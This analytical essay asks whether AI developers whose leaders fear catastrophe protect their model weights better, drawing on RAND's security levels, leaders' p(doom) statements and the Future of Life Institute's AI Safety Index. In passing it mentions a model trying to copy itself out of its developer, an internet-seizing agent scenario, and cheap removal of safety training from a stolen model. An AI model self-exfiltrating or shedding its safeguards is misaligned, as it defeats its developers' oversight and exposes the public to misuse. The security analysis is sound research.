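# Do AI developers whose leaders fear catastrophe more protect their models better? The evidence from public scorecards

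## Why the security of model weights is used to test stated fears

Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, and some put the chance at 10 to 25 per cent. Outside organisations publish scorecards that rate AI developers on a common set of criteria, including security. Comparing a leader's stated estimate with the company's rating is one way to test whether the fear influences what the company does. The protection of model weights against theft suits this comparison well because a chief executive can reduce the risk of theft with money and rules.

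### What a thief gains from a copy

A large AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using huge quantities of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the file can run the model.

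*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a long study by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else a developer owns. Training a leading model from scratch takes data, engineering skill and enormous computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network before training begins, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

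The weights are also easier to guard than the developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many people need to know it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and few of the people who use them need to read the whole file.

Theft of the weights undoes the developer's safeguards because most of them depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Customers normally use a private model by sending requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API), which lets the developer filter the answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that the company had given a contractor. A developer can shut off that kind of access but cannot recall a stolen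 copy of the weights.

The only safeguard left in a stolen copy is the model's trained reluctance to help with harmful requests, which can be removed for little money. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), the head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, reported that his group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model anyone could download, for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not very capable, and developers have since tried to make their open models resist such tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists retraining a model to remove its safeguards as an attack that works, and adds that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a company does.

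Ladish worried as much about a stolen model reaching a rival developer or a state as about it reaching terrorists. An actor under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to keep up the original developer's precautions, and may train it further and faster. Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that the original developer is also affected, because if its research-accelerating models leak immediately, it cannot spend much time on safety without losing its lead.

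This is largely a forecast. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

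### RAND's five security levels

A measure of how well a company protects its weights has to specify the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of gaining access to weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection a system needs to withstand the matching class. The table lists the levels. Its descriptions of the attackers' resources come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario that restates them from RAND.

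| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals |
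| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and SL2 includes no measures against insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 reduces the number of people who can access the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires the weights, except those serving customers, to be kept on a network with no outside connection. It also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3.

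In 2024 RAND stated that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach that level, the top of its scale. The experts it consulted agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So people in the field agree much more closely on what a claim of SL2 means than on what a claim of SL4 means.

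A security level also depends on the weakest route to the weights. Strong network security does not make up for an employee who can be bribed, or for a spare copy on a poorly protected machine. The level is therefore hard to judge from a few published measures, even impressive ones.

### The levels developers have reached

No AI company publishes an independent finding that it has reached a particular level, so the estimates come from informed outsiders. In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Dean wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably still at SL2 for weights, and that Google might be at SL3. His estimate depended on the risk from insiders, as he assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily work. He also applied a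 strict test, requiring a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights within two months.

A month later, in her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She noted that no company states its position publicly. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies slightly higher, at broadly SL3 with some SL4 measures in place, but it gave no breakdown by company.

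SL5 is still some way off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from the same task force, aim to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. They stress that secure buildings and specialised chips take years to arrange. The project's own page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology), says that on the default path AI research will likely be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

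These are guesses by people with good contacts, and they have at least changed in a plausible direction. But they vary little between companies, which makes it harder to test whether they track leaders' fears. If most of the leading companies are within a level or so of SL3, differences between them will be hard to see from outside.

### From a stated fear to a security budget

The argument is that a leader who believes AI may cause a catastrophe should spend heavily on security. Some of the possible catastrophes start with stolen model weights, and better security would prevent some of those. If the loss is large enough, even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal of money.

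Written out, the argument has five terms:

- p is the chance of catastrophe;
- q is the share of that chance that runs through stolen weights;
- r is the share of the theft risk that better security removes;
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- c is the cost of the better security.

The chance of a catastrophe that begins with theft is p × q. Better security lowers it by p × q × r, and multiplying by L gives the expected loss avoided. Spending makes sense when that exceeds the cost:

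**p × q × r × L > c**

This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), leaves companies to make the same judgement about their research secrets, weighing each secret's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

A leader's stated estimate gives only p, the probability of catastrophe, and not q, the share of that danger that comes from stolen weights. Suppose one leader puts p at 25 per cent but q at just 4 per cent, perhaps because the main fear is that the company's own systems will escape control. Another puts both p and q at 10 per cent. Both leaders then face a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe from theft. If better security would halve that risk, and each values the loss at an illustrative $1 trillion, each should be willing to pay up to $5 billion for it. They have the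 same motive to improve security, although the first leader's stated estimate is two and a half times as high. If the first leader's q were 2 per cent, that leader's motive would be half the other's.

The example somewhat exaggerates how separate the two fears are. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, and say the defences against it overlap substantially with those against states. A leader who fears loss of control therefore has some reason to pay for the same protection, even if they have little fear of theft.

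The other terms are likely to differ too. The value of r depends on what rivals do, because a thief who finds one company well guarded can try another, or download an open model that is nearly as good. Dean argued in 2025 that the open models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had come close enough to the leading American models to weaken American developers' incentive to protect weights. L depends on whose losses the leader counts. Developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a leader who counts harm to everyone will estimate a far larger L than one who counts only harm to the company.

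Cost may be the most troublesome term. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid it alone at a disadvantage. Stein-Perlman concluded that even a company devoted to safety should not adopt SL5 unilaterally, in part because less careful competitors would rush ahead. On that view, a leader with a strong, sincere fear of catastrophe could still hold back on security, believing that the world is safer if the more careful company leads. Fear then raises both p and c, so the formula no longer determines whether security should increase or decrease.

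The formula also leaves out the commercial motive. Weights are expensive property, and a leader with no fear of catastrophe would still protect them. Ladish thought existing incentives might be enough to carry companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. If he was right, belief in catastrophe should affect security mainly above SL3, which is about the level the leading companies have reached in the 2026 estimate. Good security below that level is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

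Security also does not improve smoothly with motive, since a company either builds the isolated network or does not. Suppose two leaders agree that q is 4 per cent, that the next step up would remove a tenth of the theft risk, and that the loss is again $1 trillion. The leader whose p is 10 per cent should pay up to $400 million for the step, and the leader whose p is 25 per cent should pay up to $1 billion. Both companies would take the step at $200 million, and neither would at $2 billion. They would decide differently only if it cost between $400 million and $1 billion.

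A higher estimate therefore predicts better security only if the other terms do not differ enough to cancel its effect. Across several hundred companies, such differences might average out if they were unrelated to p. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so one leader's unusual view of q could reverse the predicted order.

The comparison requires two things for each company. The first is an estimate of the risk of catastrophe from someone with real influence over the budget. The estimate must be a probability, or convert to one without much guesswork, and must refer to roughly the same event as other leaders' estimates. The second is a security rating that measures how well the company protects its weights, separately from how much it publishes, and is fine-grained enough to distinguish companies that may all be near SL3.

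## What company leaders have said about the odds of catastrophe

Among the heads of leading AI developers, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have publicly put a probability on catastrophe. The others have answered without giving a number, or have barely answered. Interviewers usually ask for the number as "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

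### The two leaders with a number

Amodei gave his best-known figure on 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington run by the news site Axios. Asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. The two figures add up to 100 per cent and leave out any middling future, so they look like a rough split between good and bad. "Really, really badly" also need not mean that everyone dies.

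Before that, Amodei had given a range of 10 to 25 per cent, though journalists have differed on which event it refers to. Axios' *What if they're right?*, from mid-2025, presented it as the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gave it the same meaning in October 2026, but another Axios report that autumn called it the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

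In the opening of his long essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) gives no odds and warns that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". In September 2026 he warned that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents in seizing control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. He gave no probability for that forecast, and his 25 per cent estimate has no deadline.

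Musk has been giving warnings for longer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that collects such statements because it grades companies partly on how openly they discuss extreme risks, traces his back to 2014, when he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In September 2023 he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero. At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent. On Senator Ted Cruz's podcast he gave the same range for the chance that AI destroys humanity within 5 to 10 years, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). This is the only percentage cited here from either Musk or Amodei that has a time span.

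Later reports often give only the top of Musk's range, about 20 per cent. Musk's own statements have varied more. In July 2026 *The Economist* asked whether he still saw a 10 to 20 per cent risk of killer robots ending civilisation, and he did not deny it, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026). At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that September, an interviewer asked whether everyone would be dead within ten years, and Musk joked that everyone would die some day anyway, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported. The same month he told China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster, that a good outcome was about 90 per cent likely and a bad one about 10 per cent, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин*.

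### The leaders without one

Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his tone the most. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", and as warning in 2023 of "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would "feel impressive but manageable". On 30 July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" and refused to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

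Six weeks later, in an interview with *Fortune* on 11 September, Altman came closer to setting an upper limit. He said it was unacceptable to run a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone before the end of the decade, as OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* reported. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* also reports his claim that OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would. If he meant this literally, he puts the risk from OpenAI's own work up to 2030 below 10 per cent. In the same interview he said that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems consistent with human values. The two positions are compatible if he expects to stop in time, and he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause.

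Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has often warned about AI's risks, but the Future of Life Institute's collection contains no percentage from him. He wants the world to take those risks as seriously as climate change, and he has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Like Amodei and Altman, he signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer, came closest to giving a figure at the company. She said the chance was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

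Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is much less worried about AI escaping human control. In a 2024 podcast he described deception as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused on the risks it could see today. But he also said he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy actor, such as an adversarial government, having very powerful AI. Such a government could get it by stealing a developer's weights. In the formula for security spending, Zuckerberg may have a low p (the overall chance of catastrophe) and a high q (the share of that chance that involves theft).

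The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that leadership at Mistral, the French company led by Arthur Mensch, "consistently downplays — and at times dismisses — frontier risk", meaning the dangers of the most advanced models. Chinese chief executives have said little. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public. Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. His signature suggests serious concern, but it can't be converted into a probability.

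| Leader | Number | Outcome | Time span | Occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 10–25% | AI destroys humanity, in the reporters' words | None | By mid-2025 | Axios |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios conference, September 2025 | Axios |
| Musk (xAI) | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None | Saudi summit, 2024 | Future of Life Institute |
| Musk | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | 5–10 years | Ted Cruz's podcast | TMZ |
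| Musk | About 10% | A bad outcome | None | China Media Group, September 2026 | Life.ru |
| Altman (OpenAI) | None ("very low") | AI wipes out humanity | None | Capitol Hill, July 2026 | TMZ |
| Altman | None (10% is "unacceptable") | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | *Fortune* interview, September 2026 | OKdiario |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | None | AI as serious a risk as climate change | None | Press interview, 2023 | Future of Life Institute |
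| Zuckerberg (Meta) | None | Deception is a "theoretical" risk | "Longer-term" | Podcast, 2024 | Future of Life Institute |
| Mensch (Mistral) | None | Leadership downplays or dismisses the risk | None | Assessment of July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |

### Different outcomes and no common deadline

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) applies a standard from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Under this standard, a forecast should include a measurable event and a deadline. Musk's remark on Cruz's podcast includes both, but his other figures do not, and Amodei's 25 per cent includes neither.

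Amodei gave no deadline, so it is uncertain which of the two men sees the greater risk. If the risk is the same every year, Musk's 10 to 20 per cent over 5 to 10 years is between about 1 per cent a year (10 per cent over ten years) and 4.4 per cent a year (20 per cent over five). Amodei's 25 per cent is about 2.8 per cent a year if he meant the next ten years, which is in the middle of Musk's range, but about 0.6 per cent a year if he meant the next fifty, which is below it. A company sets its security budget for the next year or two, so the yearly risk is what should influence it.

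The leaders' estimates also cover different outcomes. Nobody knows what share of the futures that Amodei would call really bad involve extinction, but if it is half, his estimate implies a 12.5 per cent chance of extinction, near the bottom of Musk's range.

Another problem is that an estimate may or may not already allow for the steps people will take to prevent the disaster. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic, because the higher the risk climbed, the more likely humanity would be to rally against it. If leaders instead estimate the risk that remains after people respond, and count their own company's precautions, a leader who plans excellent security would give a lower number than one who plans none. Stated estimates would then fall as security improved, which is the opposite of the pattern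 the comparison looks for.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". More precisely defined forecasts are much lower. Harford cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, whose AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Nobody can check those numbers yet either, but the project also forecasts smaller disasters, which will allow an earlier test of its methods. The gap is a reason to treat the leaders' figures as a rough sign of how worried they are, useful at most for ranking them by concern.

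### Whose estimate counts for a company

The leader who talks most about risk does not always control the money. At Google, Hassabis runs the laboratory, but it relies on data centres and security staff at the parent company, which Pichai runs. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and that Google's do not. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Pichai said that the biggest risk could be missing out. His "pretty high" remark from the same year makes his view hard to classify, but the people who approve Google's spending are probably less worried than Hassabis's warnings suggest.

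Alexandr Wang leads Meta's AI development, but Mark Zuckerberg's views should count because he controls the company and has stated them publicly. Yann LeCun called fears of extinction "complete B.S." while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, but he has since left and runs his own company.

OpenAI's rank among the companies whose leaders discuss catastrophe depends on whose estimate is used. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, is far more worried than Altman. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November Christiano said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Using his figure would move OpenAI from near the bottom of these companies to the top. Altman's view is the better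 one to use for now, because the leadership can still override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index urges OpenAI to remove.

At Anthropic, too, the more senior leader has given the less precise estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was over 10 per cent. His estimate has an outcome and a deadline, so it is better defined than anything Amodei has said. But Hubinger runs a research team, so Amodei's figure is more relevant, although Amodei shares control of the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a single special share gives the founders as a group 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters.

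### Whether the warnings are marketing

Hubinger made his remark in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Many people dismissed the remark as a blunder or as "fear marketing" for a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The suspicion has some logic, since a company that calls its technology dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it extremely powerful. Quartz had already written that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

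The best evidence against the charge is that some leaders gave their warnings before they had an AI product to sell. Musk called AI the biggest existential threat nine years before he founded xAI. Altman predicted the end of the world in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI and seven years before it released ChatGPT. His early statements are slightly weaker evidence than Musk's, because he had a laboratory to staff and fund, and fear of badly built AI was part of its appeal. The dates help Amodei least, because his earliest warning in the Future of Life Institute's list is from 2023, when Anthropic was already selling its Claude models. He told Congress that year that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years. The leader with the highest estimate therefore has the thinnest early record in that list, though a short list of press quotations is a poor guide to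 what he believed before.

The leaders of Meta and Mistral play the danger down, though they would have the same reason to frighten the public if fear sold AI. This is some further evidence that other leaders' warnings are not a sales tactic, but a sceptic can reply that Anthropic profits from a reputation for caution because its rivals do not have one.

Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares became available on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX. The warning and the page count are weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear catastrophe, because companies have legal reasons to disclose anything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's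 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. The prospectus also gives little sign that Anthropic uses fear as marketing. thezvi found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and judged that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If the company thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, it would have had reason to give the subject more space.

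A warning can be sincere and still help sell the company. Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* reported that investors bought the shares despite the warnings. The investor Paul Kedrosky compared the mood to catching the last plane out before things get really bad.

Understatement may distort a comparison with security ratings as much as exaggeration does. Altman became more reassuring as OpenAI grew into a very large business that needed the goodwill of investors and lawmakers. He may have changed his mind as he learned more about how the models behave, or he may have kept his old opinion and stopped voicing it. In the second case, taking "very low" as his real estimate ranks OpenAI too far down the list of companies whose leaders fear catastrophe.

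## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is a scorecard on which outside experts grade AI developers, from A+ to F, on how responsibly they build and release their systems. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions since November 2024. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the third on 2 December 2025, and the fourth came out in July 2026. The institute aims for two editions a year, but its home page listed no winter edition at the start of December 2026, so the July grades are current.

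The index is an obvious choice for a comparison with leaders' fears because it includes the companies of both leaders who have put a number on the risk of catastrophe, and its reviewers judge every company by the same criteria. But very little of the grade depends on security, so it is a limited measure of how well the companies protect their models.

### From evidence to grade

For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website that compares AI models. It then considered whether each company was still investing in advanced models, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one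 more edition because of its research effort.

The criteria are 37 indicators, each covering one practice or outcome, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The institute groups them into six domains. The last column of the table shows how much one indicator would contribute to the overall score if all indicators in its domain counted equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Subject | Share of overall score per indicator |
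|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published policies for managing dangerous capabilities | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers | 4.2% |
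| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about products, risks and public policy | 1.7% |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own technical documents, policies, blog posts and interviews, but also from press reports and benchmark results. On 20 April they emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Four companies did not, including xAI, which had answered in the past. The grades do not reflect anything leaders said or did after the June cut-off, including Altman's refusal in July to give a figure and Christiano's arrival on OpenAI's board in September.

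Seven reviewers then graded the evidence. Six are academics, among them Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded every company in the domains that matched their expertise, giving one letter per domain on a written scale. In the Current Harms domain, for example, a C means occasional moderate failures with serious harms mostly under control, and an F means widespread failures.

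The reviewers decided which indicators in a domain mattered most. The institute converted their letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

### The grades in July 2026 and December 2025

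The December figures in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's page for its winter edition, which did not include Mistral.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Change in score | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | −0.01 | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | −0.07 | C |
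| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | +0.22 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | −0.24 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | −0.11 | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | −0.52 | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | −0.55 | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | n/a | F |

The top three barely moved between the two editions. Meta was the only company to improve, rising from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The editions are not perfectly comparable, because the panel has changed slightly and the institute has added two indicators to Current Harms, on military use and on companies' responses to safety incidents. The December edition had eight reviewers and 35 indicators, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. But at equal weights, the two new indicators could have lowered a company's overall score by at most 0.15, much less than xAI and DeepSeek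 lost.

The July edition lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the summary table but as a C+ in the text of the results section. The C fits the other grades better, because the institute evidently rounds down. It gave Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), and xAI an F for 0.65, which is closer to a D- (0.7). A company therefore needs a full 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI narrowly reached that score in December but fell just short in July, so the C+ in the text may be left over from the earlier edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C.

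OpenAI's letter grade changed because its score fell by 0.03. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, the score came from 42 letter grades, and lowering four of them by one step each would account for the fall. If only three reviewers graded each domain, lowering two grades by one step each would be enough. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by even less, 0.01, so a comparison should treat them as tied.

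The Safety Frameworks grades relate more closely to weight security, because companies use these frameworks to promise protections for dangerous models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks and hold the top five places in this domain. The other four companies have only signed general commitments that other bodies drew up. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

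For the five companies that had published plans, the reviewers mostly assessed the quality of the plan. They thought Anthropic's was the most detailed in its definitions, thresholds and assignment of responsibility. They faulted OpenAI's for letting the leadership overrule the company's safety advisers, and Google DeepMind's for being unclear about who makes the decisions. A company with no published plan does badly whatever it does in private, so the disclosure effect is probably strong here. It may be strongest for the Chinese companies, since the institute suggests that they publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they answer to regulators instead.

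Mistral objected to its grade on different grounds, telling Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose weights the developer publishes so that customers can adapt them and add their own controls. The objection has some force on theft, because anyone can download the weights without stealing them. But it does not explain the rest of Mistral's result. The reviewers failed the company in five of the six domains, including company structure and whistleblowing, where publishing weights should make no difference.

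### How little of the score depends on weight security

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it considers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks connected with their models. This is a poor substitute because a developer could assess those risks well and still keep its weights on a badly protected server. One indicator, for instance, is whether a developer tests its models for the ability to help with cyberattacks.

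The institute also struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice when it assesses other practices, because companies choose what to publish. It has to assume that their official reports are true. It relies mainly on its survey to fill these gaps, but none of the survey's four parts is mainly about security. They cover whistleblowing (16 questions), outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

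Security does enter the index by one narrow route. One of the four Safety Frameworks indicators, Risk Treatment, concerns the measures a company has adopted to reduce the risks it has identified. The institute took the domain's indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates safety frameworks itself, and this one has three main parts:

- containment, or control of access to the model, which includes protecting its weights;
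- deployment, or the prevention of misuse and accidents once people are using the model;
- assurance, or positive evidence that the model is safe.

The reviewers had thin and uneven evidence on containment. Google DeepMind's entry was the most specific because the company's framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. The only comment on weight security in the institute's summary of the domain is the reviewers' praise for this approach. The institute also noted that Google has adopted RAND's goals and principles for each level but not the concrete measures RAND lists.

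The other entries contain less detail. OpenAI's lists security controls among the safeguards for highly capable models, and another part of the sheet notes that its framework calls for regular third-party security audits. The entry on Anthropic's mitigations refers to a package of safeguards the company calls "ASL-3 protections", without explaining how they secure the weights. The entries for Meta and xAI list measures such as refusals and filters but do not mention protecting the weights. Together, the entries show which security levels Google recommends for dangerous models, but not whether any company had reached them.

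To see roughly how much containment could matter, suppose that the four Safety Frameworks indicators count equally, and so do the three parts of Risk Treatment. Containment's share of the overall score is then:

**1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/72, or about 1.4%**

The indicator also covers continuous monitoring, and counting that as a fourth part would reduce containment's share to about 1 per cent. Three of the four Governance & Accountability indicators are about whistleblowing, which therefore makes up 12.5 per cent of the score, nine times containment's share under the three-part count.

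Containment counts for 1.4 per cent of the overall score, so a company that raised its containment grade from F to A, and changed nothing else, would add less than 0.06 to its score. On the July figures, only Alibaba Cloud would move up the ranking, overtaking Z.ai, if it went from the worst possible protection of its weights to excellent protection.

These figures are only illustrations, because the reviewers set their own weights. A reviewer could have ignored containment if they thought the evidence too thin, or let it decide half of the Safety Frameworks grade. If every reviewer in the domain had given it half the weight, the same improvement from F to A would add 0.33 to the overall score, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nobody can work out the true share from the published results, because the reviewers gave a single grade for the whole domain.

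The Safety Frameworks grade is only slightly better than the overall score for comparing security. At equal weights, containment makes up one-twelfth of the grade, so improving it from an F to an A would raise the grade by a third of a point, or about one step, such as from a C to a C+. OpenAI is one step above Google DeepMind in this domain, but containment probably isn't the reason, since Google DeepMind was the one the reviewers praised for security.

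### Leaders' warnings as part of the score

The index also grades how leaders talk about catastrophe. One of the ten Information Sharing indicators, Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement, covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and how often, how specifically and how prominently they discuss it. The institute leaves technical papers and safety frameworks out of this indicator, so the evidence consists of things like interviews, testimony, blog posts and signed statements. At equal weights its share is:

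**1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7%**

Leaders' statements about catastrophe therefore count for slightly more than containment does, as does a company's engagement with the institute's own survey, another of the ten indicators. Reviewers could set their own weights here too, so one who thought such statements meant little could have given both indicators almost no weight.

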